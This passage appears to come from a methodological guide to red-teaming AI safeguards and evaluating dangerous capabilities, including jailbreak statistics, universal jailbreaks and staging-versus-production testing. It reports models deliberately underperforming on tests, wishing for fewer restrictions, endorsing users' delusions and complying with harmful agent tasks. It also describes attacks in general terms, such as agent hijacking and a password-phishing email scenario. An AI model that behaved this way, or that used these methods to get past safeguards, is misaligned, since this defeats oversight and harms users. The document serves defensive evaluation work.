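If a single attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Which figure to use depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone writing an exploit can run it, see whether it works and try again, so the chance across all attempts is the relevant figure. Someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks to discover a mistake, so the success rate of a single attempt is more realistic.

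Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without its safeguards by having it try to develop exploits from 50 types of crash in the Firefox browser, with five attempts at each. It produced a working exploit in 88.4 percent of the 250 attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model could break into a complete browser.

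#### Time and token budget

A token is a short piece of text, and a token budget limits how much a model can read and write during a task. Testers who want to compare a model with people should give both a similar amount of time. If they want to find the limit of the model's abilities instead, they should give it as large a token budget as a serious attacker could afford.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a task that involved predicting how RNA sequences behave and designing new ones. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, and made eight attempts. It did better on nearly every measure in a separate condition, where it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight marked reports from an older model's attempts. Because the extra time and tokens were introduced together with the reports, it isn't clear how much each contributed. Anthropic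 didn't compare the results from this condition with the human ones.

Automatically prompting a model to continue each time it stops early doesn't always help much. ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploits against the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, divides progress towards a full exploit into 16 steps. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.44 steps without these prompts and only 10.75 with them. Both conditions had the same limit of 300 turns, so a larger limit might still have helped.

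#### Expert help

Anthropic's chemistry testers found that the model gave more help to people who brought more expertise. Getting the model's best scientific work still takes a lot of knowledge of both the science and language models, according to Anthropic. An exercise with only scientists or only professional red teamers could therefore underestimate the danger. In Anthropic's trial of catastrophic biological scenarios, each of the five teams had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models.

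The test also needs people without the model, or else nobody can tell what the model added. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

Both groups can use search engines and other ordinary tools. If people can't do the task at all without the model but can with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as grounds for the closest scrutiny.

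In an experiment by Wan and colleagues, 31 technically trained novices spent an hour on a hacking challenge without Llama 3 and another hour on a similar one with it. They completed 32 stages without the model and 39 with it, so the ratio U is about 1.22. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects, so the model may still have helped. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They also want claims of safety to rest on a test of whether the effect is acceptably small, since a result can lack statistical significance just because the study had too few participants.

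#### When to stop

Testers can stop once the model clearly crosses the threshold the decision depends on. Stopping after a low score is harder to justify. One reasonable rule is to continue until the effort exceeds, by some margin, what the expected attacker could manage, and until several kinds of improvement have stopped raising the score. The ExploitBench result shows why one kind isn't enough. Prompting the model to persist had nearly stopped helping, but better software might still have raised the score.

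Before testing starts, the team should write down its rule for deciding when the score has levelled off. Otherwise, under pressure to release the model, it may decide this too early, while the score is just below the threshold.

### Which version each finding rests on

Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, several snapshots with broad safety training, and the final release candidate. Testers can use the helpful-only snapshots to measure the model's abilities, the safety-trained snapshots to see what the training changed, and the release candidate to assess the model customers would get. Comparing them can also show whether a dangerous ability is growing during training.

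The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mixes versions in a similar way. By default its results come from the final models, but there are important exceptions:

| Evidence | Version tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological red teaming and uplift trials | An earlier helpful-only snapshot | Experts found strong help with established methods and weak original ideas |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | The same kind of snapshot | 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks |
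| Automated tests on new biological designs | The final Mythos 5 | Comparable to or better than Anthropic's previous best model |
| A planning exercise on protecting crops | The final Mythos 5 | Two of three teams of general biologists beat all three specialist teams |
| Anthropic's cyber benchmarks | The final Mythos 5, safeguards off | A working Firefox exploit in 88.4 percent of attempts |
| AISI's simulated networks | Early snapshots | Completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts, but failed to complete two others |

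Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of its higher biological threshold, at which a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It based this conclusion on both the helpful-only snapshot and the final model. Anthropic didn't directly compare the two and said it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

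That expectation is plausible and would be fairly easy to check. The RNA task didn't provoke refusals, so Anthropic could run it on both versions and attribute most of any clear difference to ability. Without such a comparison, a weakness the red teamers found might exist only in the earlier snapshot.

Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity capability scores for Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, and Anthropic considers the product roughly as capable as Opus 4.8 at cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, again describes one model in two forms, with extra safeguards on the form for general use.

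### The gap in Llama 3

When a model's weights are public, outsiders can measure the difference between the protected and unmitigated versions. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI did this for Meta's Llama 3 family, using models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions and compliance with a separate set of dangerous requests.

The models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the requests when their safety training was intact, and with up to 95 percent after it was removed. Their accuracy on knowledge questions stayed almost the same, ranging from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest.

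Dombrowski and colleagues combined the results by multiplying accuracy by compliance. This is the (1 − r)s formula again, but here refusals belong in the score because the aim is to estimate what a user would get. A model with 85 percent accuracy would score about 0.04 if it complied with 5 percent of requests and 0.81 if it complied with 95 percent. Most of the models with safeguards scored below 0.05 regardless of size, while the scores of those with safeguards removed rose with size. Someone who tested only the protected versions would have missed that larger models could do more for an attacker.

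The comparison is convincing, but the scores don't measure danger directly. A model that guessed at random among four answers and complied with 95 percent of requests would score 0.24 without knowing any biology. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate dangerous ability if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, notes that the small datasets may not reveal everything the models can do, so the scores could also be too low. The researchers also didn't compare the models' answers with what a person could find without them.

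### A product that nobody can buy

An obvious criticism of these tests is that customers can't buy the models being tested. Fable 5 isn't sold without its classifiers, let alone in its helpful-only version, so the public may learn little about the product from a frightening score.

Anthropic gives vetted partners Mythos 5, the less protected model. Anthropic tested cyber abilities with the safeguards off partly because this matches what those partners can use. Employees may also have access, and so may anyone who takes over a partner's account.

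Safeguards can fail as well. Anthropic describes Fable 5's cyber safeguards as extremely difficult to break, though not impossible.

The risk of theft is probably the strongest reason to test a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe such attackers currently prioritize this.

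The criticism is a good reason to interpret the tests carefully, but not to skip them. The unmitigated score is an estimate of what happens after a theft, a breach or a misuse of privileged access. Assessing the risk also requires an estimate of how likely those events are. It would be misleading to quote the score as though every customer could get the same help as from the unmitigated model. The criticism hardly applies to open-weight models.

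### How helpful-only training changes other behaviour

Training a model not to refuse can change much more than its refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning made models misbehave in ways the training hadn't targeted.

Researchers have compared several helpful-only models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, with their ordinary counterparts. The results varied a good deal. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 sometimes wished for fewer restrictions, while the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests and often expressed regret after complying with others. Most of the helpful-only models endorsed users' delusions. Most also kept helping with harmful requests when instructed to refuse, so they would be a poor choice for testing whether a system prompt works.

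The researchers also trained their own models to comply and saw many of the same problems. Similar amounts of training on harmless material didn't produce serious misbehaviour, which suggests that the compliance training was responsible. Training the models to have a consistent character as well as to comply reduced many of the problems, though the models still tended to endorse delusions. The side effects therefore seem to depend heavily on how a developer makes its helpful-only version, which developers rarely publish.

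One side effect, deliberate underperformance, can also distort capability scores. In a simple arithmetic test, researchers gave models a goal and then information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the ordinary version. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected it, so the comparison may partly reflect evaluation awareness. Even so, a planner can't assume that a model that never refuses is always trying its best.

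If a helpful-only agent deletes files or deceives its user in a test, the released model might still never do so. Good behaviour by the helpful-only version doesn't show that the released model will behave well either, so the released model is the better one to test for a model's own tendencies. Anthropic ran its automated behaviour audit on both the final Mythos 5 and the helpful-only version, which lets testers see how much the extra training changed the model's behaviour.

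## Testing whether safeguards hold under attack

If a model without safeguards could help someone do serious harm, its developer needs to know how much effort it takes to get that help despite the safeguards. It also helps to know what the attacker gets for that effort and whether anyone steps in before the harm is done. Testing only whether somebody can get through isn't much use. The answer would nearly always be yes, since AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, as The Indian Express reported in May 2026.

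### Making the claim testable

The claim that safeguards work becomes testable once the developer specifies which harmful results it covers, who is attacking, how much time and skill they have, and how often the developer can tolerate failure. For example, a user might ask an office assistant to email colleagues in the finance director's name and request their passwords. The developer might claim that an employee with an ordinary account and no security training has at most a 5 percent chance of getting that email sent in up to eight hours of trying.

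The developer should derive the 5 percent limit from the harm it can tolerate. If 40 employees a year would try, and the company could cope with two successes a year, the limit would be two out of 40, or 5 percent. If the company could accept only one success in ten years, the limit would be 0.25 percent, which is much harder to demonstrate.

For harms with many steps, such as building a weapon, the test has to represent the harmful result as a set of requests. Clymer and colleagues propose that experts on the threat write requests covering the main ways of causing the harm. If there are too many ways to cover, they suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, because an attacker who can't get help with these will probably fail with the others too. The red team may rephrase the requests, split them up and take them in any order. Real attackers would need the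 answers in a particular order, so allowing any order makes the test tend to overstate the danger.

The claim must also cover every safeguard the developer relies on. AISI sorts these into system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful output; access safeguards, which keep dangerous people off the system; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. Maintenance safeguards are probably the easiest for planners to overlook, because a short test gives a patching team little to do. AISI also advises developers to have outsiders gather or review the evidence and to repeat the assessment regularly.

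### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that obtained the harmful result, divided by all attempts | Who made the attempts, and whether they were still improving |
| Effort to first success | Hours, money and computing power spent before the first success | The cost of reusing the attack afterwards |
| Breadth | Share of the request set that a single attack unlocks | Whether the answers are any good |
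| Usefulness | Quality of the output, from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unmitigated model) | How dangerous the unmitigated model is |
| Detection rate | Attacks that monitoring flagged, divided by all attacks | Whether anyone acted on the flag |
| Time to response | Time from the start of the attack to a ban, patch or other action that stops it | How much harm the attacker did in the meantime |
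| Wrongful block rate | Legitimate requests blocked, divided by all legitimate requests | How much each block costs the user |

Red teams need to report how much effort an attack takes together with how many requests it works on. The most serious finding is usually a universal jailbreak, because it works on almost every request in the set. An expert may need several hours to find one, but other people can then use it with almost no effort. Readers can therefore use the effort of discovery to estimate how long the safeguards may last, and the effort of reuse to estimate how bad things could get once someone shares the attack.

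Narrower attacks matter less when the harm takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, the attack takes much more effort and the model's work gets worse. This reasoning doesn't apply to the password email, where one success is enough.

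Grading usefulness requires deciding whether testers may know the correct answer. Clymer and colleagues consider three arrangements. In the most realistic one, testers don't know the answer and are penalized heavily for each wrong submission, because bad information would also set back a real attacker. In the one they adopt, testers can submit as often as every five minutes without penalty. In the third, the developer tells testers the answer in advance, which is sensible if they have already seen it in earlier rounds. The developer must then check that nobody feeds the answer to the model and has it repeated back. The two easier arrangements tend to make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

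The wrongful block rate belongs in the results because a system that blocks everything would score perfectly on every other measure. Even a low rate can affect a lot of people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95 percent of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

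OpenAI's biology results show a small trade-off between answering harmless requests and handling dangerous ones safely. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9 percent of a set of harmless requests, up from 91.7 percent for GPT-5.5, but the rate of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8 to 94.3 percent. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. The classifiers around the model wrongly block additional requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cyber safeguards can create friction for legitimate users.

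### Testing layers alone and together

Suppose a red team attacks the complete office assistant for a week and never gets the email sent. The company still doesn't know which safeguard stopped the attacks. Perhaps the input classifier caught every attempt, and neither the model's refusals nor the tool permissions would have worked. A routine update to the classifier could then remove the only working protection, and nobody would expect the update to matter.

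A team that tests only the separate layers can't tell how they behave in combination. Two safeguards that each catch 90 percent of attacks would together miss 1 percent if their failures were unrelated, and 10 percent if they failed on exactly the same attacks. A reasonable procedure covers both the parts and the whole:

1. Attack the model with its refusal training on and everything around it off.
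2. Add the other safeguards in observation mode, in which they record what they would have blocked but let it through. One set of attacks then gives a result for every layer.
3. Switch on blocking everywhere and have the red team attack the whole system afresh.
4. Remove one layer at a time and see how much easier the attack becomes.

The third step is necessary because attackers who are never blocked have no reason to change their approach. The results recorded in the second step therefore show only how the layers handle attacks aimed at the model, and attacks aimed at the classifiers may be quite different.

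OpenAI published figures for its GPT-5.6 monitoring that make it possible to check how much two parts of a system overlap. The monitoring scans both the user's prompt and the model's response. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it had these detection rates:

| Domain | Prompt | Response | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
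| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is a calculation from OpenAI's figures that assumes "overall" means catching an example at either point and that all three rates come from the same examples. On those assumptions, scanning prompts added less than one percentage point to cybersecurity detection, because the checks at both points mostly missed the same cases. The separate rates alone could have led someone to expect the monitoring to miss about 5 percent of cases, but it missed 19 percent. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike, which is sensible, but the figures don't show how well this works.

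OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes an exercise in which expert red teamers attacked the biological safeguards until the model stopped refusing. The classifier behind the model still identified the high-priority jailbreaks. A test that recorded only whether harmful text reached the user, and not how each layer performed, would have missed the failure of the model's refusals.

OpenAI also measured a single attack on GPT-5.6 with and without blocking. It used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 percent without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, it solved 10.0 percent, which fell to zero after OpenAI added further protections.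 The unblocked run was needed to tell whether the zero was due to the safeguards or to a jailbreak that had left the model unable to solve the tasks.

#### Bans and patches

Some safeguards, such as account bans, are hard to test alongside others. Testers who keep getting banned spend their time opening new accounts and learn less about the classifiers. Clymer and colleagues therefore don't ban anyone during the main test. They tell testers when they would have been banned and add the time they would have needed to get around the ban. A second red team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers can't use. The added time gives testers a reason to avoid detection.

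Patching is hard to test realistically because testers can work faster than real attackers. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can get through the whole request set in an afternoon, before a daily patch arrives. A real attacker might be able to use only a few answers a day because the rest of the work takes longer. In the worked example, Clymer and colleagues allow for this by patching every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If successful attacks are too rare to show how well patching works, they suggest making several variations of one jailbreak and giving them to different testers.

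### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 percent bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 300 attempts fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 1 percent. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts would be less than 5 percent. A single success would raise the bound only to about 1.6 percent, but it would matter much more than that increase suggests if the attack were universal.

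A safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. So even after the red team fails 300 times in a row, an attacker could still be more likely than not to succeed within 100 attempts. To show that such an attacker has at most a 5 percent chance, the red team would need about 5,800 failures in a row. As a rule of thumb, it needs 58 failed attempts for every attempt it expects the attacker to make.

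OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the rate at which the model resisted instructions planted in outside content rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 330 of them for an even chance of succeeding at least once, up from 18. That is a big improvement, but 330 attempts may take little effort for someone who can automate them. The rate is also an average, so some tasks may be much easier to attack than others.

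OpenAI used a better measure in a separate test with simulated attackers who adapt over several turns. It counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Plotting this result against n shows how quickly protection declines with more attempts, without assuming that the attempts are independent. The test covered only the model's own refusals, not the production safeguards.

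### Attackers who learn

Red team attempts shouldn't be assumed to be independent, because people learn from failure. For example, according to OpenAI, AISI took six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The attack then produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

If AISI had made one attempt a minute, a hypothetical pace, and stopped after five hours without a success, it would have had 300 failures and could have reported an upper bound of 1 percent on the success rate. With another hour of testing, it would have found an attack that worked on everything. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the assumption that the 301st attempt was no more likely to succeed than the first would have been badly wrong.

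Dependence between attempts can also make a test look more thorough than it is. If one person tries 300 variations of the same idea and all of them fail, the result is closer to one failed attempt than to 300. If the operator bans accounts or patches weaknesses during the test, later attempts may be less likely to succeed. The simple formula can therefore be wrong in either direction.

One partial solution is to count whole campaigns instead of attempts. A campaign is everything one person or team does within an agreed budget, including learning. If ten separate teams each spend eight hours attacking the office assistant and all fail, the upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 26 percent. Supporting the 5 percent claim would require 59 teams, all failing, and the 0.25 percent claim would require about 1,200. The teams also need to resemble the expected attackers and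 must not share methods.

Hardly anyone will pay for 1,200 teams, so claims about very rare failures need other evidence. Clymer and colleagues record how many requests each tester has fulfilled after each hour of work, then combine the resulting curves and extrapolate them. This uses much more of the information from each campaign than a pass-or-fail result does. But extrapolation is risky because a tester may fulfil no new requests for six hours, then find a universal jailbreak and quickly fulfil many. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend continuing the test for as long as the product is in use, perhaps through a public bounty programme.

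A developer can also overestimate a model's robustness by training it against the red team's attacks and then testing it on similar ones. OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an automated attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. These prompts help check whether the model has learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. Human attackers may still try something that OpenAI's automated attackers would not.

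### Published results

AISI broke the safeguards in most of its published tests, so the useful measure is how much effort this took. The summary of *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by AISI's red team lead, Xander Davies, reports five hours for jailbreaks that enabled biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A model's capability did little to predict how well it resisted attack, and the summary credits the progress to engineering work on safeguards. The difference between harms is a good reason to limit claims about safeguards to the harms tested, since a developer who has made biological misuse difficult may have done very little about fraud.

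In 2025 AISI also worked with OpenAI alongside the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a secondary account, describes tests of the product as a whole. CAISI looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. AISI's work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or changes to policies and classifiers. OpenAI also checked its improved monitoring against universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. The work clearly helped fix the product, but without knowing how many attempts or hours it took, we can't tell whether the number of reports reflects a weak system or the testers' hard work.

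xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August of that year, has success rates but lacks a baseline. xAI put a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks into the system prompt, on top of the model's safety training, and also used filters to reject some classes of request. It then tried thousands of harmful queries in several languages:

| Test of Grok 4 through the API | Harmful result |
|---|---|
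| Harmful queries | 0.00 |
| The same queries with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 |
| The same queries with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 |
| Harmful tasks for an agent, with no jailbreak | 0.14 |
| Attempts to hijack an agent | 0.02 |

xAI reports that the added protections greatly reduced harmful answers, but it gives no figures for Grok 4 without them. It did remove safeguards for its tests of biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Those tests used different questions, so subtracting one set of results from the other would be meaningless. The improvement may well have been large, but readers can't tell how large.

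The 0.00 also needs careful reading because xAI rounded to two decimal places, so 14 harmful answers to 3,000 queries would still appear as 0.00. The agent result is more worrying because Grok 4 complied with 14 percent of harmful agent tasks even without a jailbreak attempt. A claim based on the chat results wouldn't hold for a product that lets the model use tools.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals, so neither figure measures how often attackers would get through the whole product. Part of the difference may come from the choice of prompts. The later system card says older models were expected to do worse on its fixed tests because automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those models. If the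 91.5 percent comes from a similar set of prompts, the gap probably exaggerates how much harder Astra would be to jailbreak than Sol for an attacker starting afresh.

None of these exercises measured the slower layers very well. OpenAI says it escalates suspicious accounts for review and may restrict or ban them, but it gives no detection rate or response time. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether someone attacking GPT-5.5 through an ordinary account would have kept the account for six hours.

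### A fixed attack and the next one

After a red team reports a jailbreak, the developer usually patches it and tries it again. This is worth doing, but it can show only that the known attack no longer works. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external campaigns. OpenAI also updated the safeguards after AISI's six-hour attack, but the version it had given AISI had a configuration error, so AISI couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI doesn't specify which layers were active when AISI found the jailbreak. Its usual cyber defences included refusal training, a classifier that detected cybersecurity content, a second model that blocked high-risk responses, and action against accounts.

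OpenAI and AISI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, over several rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, and OpenAI strengthened the system in response. The safeguards now also included classifiers that monitored the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks worked on long agent tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported attacks, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

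The zero percent from OpenAI's automated search is compatible with AISI's repeated successes because it covers one attack after OpenAI had fixed it, while AISI was free to look for new ones. To estimate how long new attacks take to find, a developer needs to run a new campaign after each round of fixes and record the hours spent. If the time to first success rises from one round to the next, the fixes are probably doing more than removing individual attacks.

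### Testers who know the design

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI information that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have: the exact wording of the safety policies, the reasoning of the model that screened responses, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Four private red-teaming organisations had similar access to the reasoning and labels for more than a month. They had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, so they already had experience with its safeguards. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch.

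Testers who are informed about the safeguards find more weaknesses for the same money because they can see why an attempt failed. Their access also helps a small team stand in for the much larger number of people who will attack the product after release. Clymer and colleagues want testers to know at least as much about the safeguards as the expected attackers will. For instance, if the developer plans to publish a description of the safeguards at launch, the red team should have it beforehand.

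The objection is that the time an informed team needs to succeed doesn't show how long an attacker would need. OpenAI didn't publish results from an equally skilled team without the extra access, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner AISI succeeded because of that access. The difference could be anything from a few minutes to several weeks.

A developer can test how much its safeguards depend on secrecy by giving two similar teams the same requests and budget, and showing the design to only one. If the informed team needs six hours to get past the safeguards and the other needs 60, secrecy is providing most of the delay. That delay protects the system for now, but an insider, a leak or a published jailbreak could end it suddenly. If both teams need about six hours, the developer has little to lose by telling testers everything. With only two teams, a difference in skill could easily be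 mistaken for the effect of knowing the design, so it would be better to use several teams of each kind.

Testers without inside knowledge of the system are usually the better choice for measuring how often monitoring detects attacks. They have to probe the system to learn how it works, and that probing may be what exposes a real attacker. An informed team can skip much of it and so set off fewer alerts. Its results are a reasonable guide to how well monitoring would detect an insider, but they may understate how often it would detect an outsider.

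Knowing how the safeguards work only helps testers who want to break them. Employees with shares in the company may be reluctant to delay a launch, and anyone can get bored after weeks of failure. If testers lose money by finding a problem, their failure to find one is weak evidence that the safeguards hold, however many hours they put in. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting through, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and exclude anyone with equity in the developer.

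## Choosing between a staging copy and the live system

A red team can attack a developer's safeguards on the live service or on a staging copy. The copy is safer and more convenient, so most of the testing usually belongs there. But the results apply to the live service only as far as the copy matches it, and some safeguards, such as the staff on duty, barely exist in a copy.

### What only production can show

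A staging system shows how the developer meant to configure the product, but the production system's actual settings may differ. For example, someone may have loosened a filter after complaints, or an update may not have reached all of the servers.

Account checks and rate limits are also easy to miss in staging, because testers usually receive ready-made accounts with no limits. If the live service allows 50 requests a day, an attack that needs 600 requests takes 12 days, which gives the operator time to notice. In staging, an automated attacker might finish in an hour, and the report would make the system look much weaker than it is.

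Monitoring probably looks more effective in staging than it is on the live system. Suppose a live service handles a million conversations a day and its monitoring wrongly flags one in a thousand. The red team's attack adds five flagged conversations to the 1,000 false alerts, and staff have time to review 200. If they choose at random, each of the five has about a 20 percent chance of review, and the chance that staff see at least one is about 67 percent. In staging, with no other traffic, the same staff would see all five. Someone still has to recognise the attack and act on it, which depends on who is working at the time and whether they have the authority to suspend an account.

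Connected services can fail in ways that a staging copy doesn't reproduce. The dummy mail server in staging may accept anything the office assistant sends. The real one might reject a message sent in the finance director's name, or time out and cause the assistant to send it ten times.

Live testing also has risks. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) warns that the extra load can slow the service for everyone and that the attacks may interfere with its defences. If the system learns from what users type, it may also learn from the attacks, so the guide advises agreeing beforehand on how far the operator can restore the system.

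### What staging allows

In staging, testers can try attacks that would be unacceptable on a live service, such as flooding the assistant with requests or having it delete a mailbox. No real employee loses any email, and no customer's data ends up in the testers' notes. (On a live system, protecting users and data has to be part of the agreement with the testers.)

Being able to reset the system matters just as much. An attack that adds a false document to the assistant's files changes the result of every later attempt, unless the testers restore the original files. Resetting also lets them change one setting at a time. If an attack works 30 times out of 100 with the output classifier off and 3 times out of 100 with it on, the classifier is very likely responsible. On the live service, a ban or a patch halfway through would spoil the comparison.

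A staging copy can also record far more than the live system, including every classifier score and tool call. These logs show whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it, which makes it much easier to tell which safeguard needs fixing.

### Checking that the copy matches

Parity is how closely the staging system matches production. It's best to check it setting by setting:

| Setting | What to compare | How a difference could mislead |
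|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, including any fine-tuning | The older model may refuse requests that the new one answers |
| System prompt | The full text | An extra instruction in staging may prevent an attack that works in production |
| Classifiers | The version, and the score at which each one blocks | A stricter threshold in staging hides attacks that would get through |
| Tools | Which tools the model has, and how they respond to errors | A dummy tool may succeed where the real one would fail |
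| Permissions | What each account and tool may read, change or send | Testers with extra rights may cause harm that ordinary users can't |
| Retrieval data | The documents the system can search, and who may open them | Dummy files may contain nothing worth leaking |
| Logging | What the system records, and who receives the alerts | Staging may raise alerts that production never sends |
| Rate limits | Requests allowed per account, per minute and per day | An attack may look faster and cheaper than it would be |

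The Japan AI Safety Institute asks planners to collect much of this information, including the system prompt, the rate limits and the permissions of plug-ins, before they design any attacks. A team that plans to use staging could collect it from both the staging copy and the live system and compare the two.

A mismatch between staging and production can produce a false pass. Suppose the office assistant's input classifier scores each request from 0 to 1. Staging blocks anything above 0.5, but production blocks only what scores above 0.8, because someone raised the threshold after the classifier kept blocking legitimate work. The red team writes 200 versions of the request for the password email. All of them score above 0.5, so staging blocks them and the team reports a success rate of zero. But if 90 of them scored below 0.8, production would have passed those 90 to the model, which might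 have complied. The testers could have found this without repeating the test if they had recorded the scores as well as the blocks.

A difference in permissions between staging and production can produce a false alarm. Suppose every staging account has administrator rights. The red team gets the assistant to send an email in the finance director's name and reports a critical weakness. In production, ordinary employees can send email only under their own names, so the attack would have failed at the last step. The finding still has some value because someone who took over an administrator's account could do the same, but that is a different and probably less urgent problem.

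Software can compare most of these settings automatically, ideally just before and just after the test. It also helps to send the same harmless prompts to both systems, several times each, because an unlisted setting may still change the answers. The plan should name any deliberate differences, such as a mail server that never delivers anything, and state whether each is likely to make the system look stronger or weaker.

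Mistakes happen even in carefully prepared tests, as with the wrongly configured version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI gave AISI.

### A Japanese exercise on a retrieval chatbot

The Japan AI Safety Institute tested its method on a chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal business documents. The chatbot uses retrieval, meaning it searches a document database and gives the model the results along with the question. The red team and its colleagues drew up seven risk scenarios and rated each for feasibility and impact. The sample scoring adds the two ratings, counting high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. A total of 5 or 6 is a high risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 2 is low.

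The team chose six scenarios for testing and left out one, in which employees use the chatbot to read documents they aren't allowed to open. The team rated that scenario's impact as high but its feasibility as low, because the environment didn't manage access rights. Leaving it out was reasonable for that system, although under the sample scoring, the scenario would have been a medium risk (3 + 1 = 4).

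The same decision would be a serious mistake at a company whose documents do have access rights. The chatbot there might have permission to search everything while each employee may read only a small part, and this could easily be the worst weakness in the product. The team can't find it by testing a staging copy without access rights, however many attacks it tries.

The seven scenarios also show why one exercise may need more than one environment. The guide recommends choosing the environment separately for each component and allows different choices for different attack scenarios. A planner with both a staging copy and a live system might divide the work like this:

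- Planting false documents, overloading the system and feeding it garbled input belong in staging, because they could damage the service or its data.
- Malicious prompts that extract confidential information or produce harmful answers can start in staging. The team can then repeat a few of them in production.
- The two scenarios about documents reaching the wrong readers depend on real permissions. The team could put a harmless marked file in a restricted folder in production, then check whether an ordinary account can get the chatbot to reveal it.

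The guide also recommends trying each attack several times, because the model's answers vary and an attack may succeed only after several failures.

### Confirming a weakness in production

A team can use both environments well by looking for weaknesses in staging and then repeating a few harmless versions of the attacks in production. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* similarly recommends reporting which endpoint (the address through which testers reached the model) a team used, and considering another round on the production system if the first took place elsewhere.

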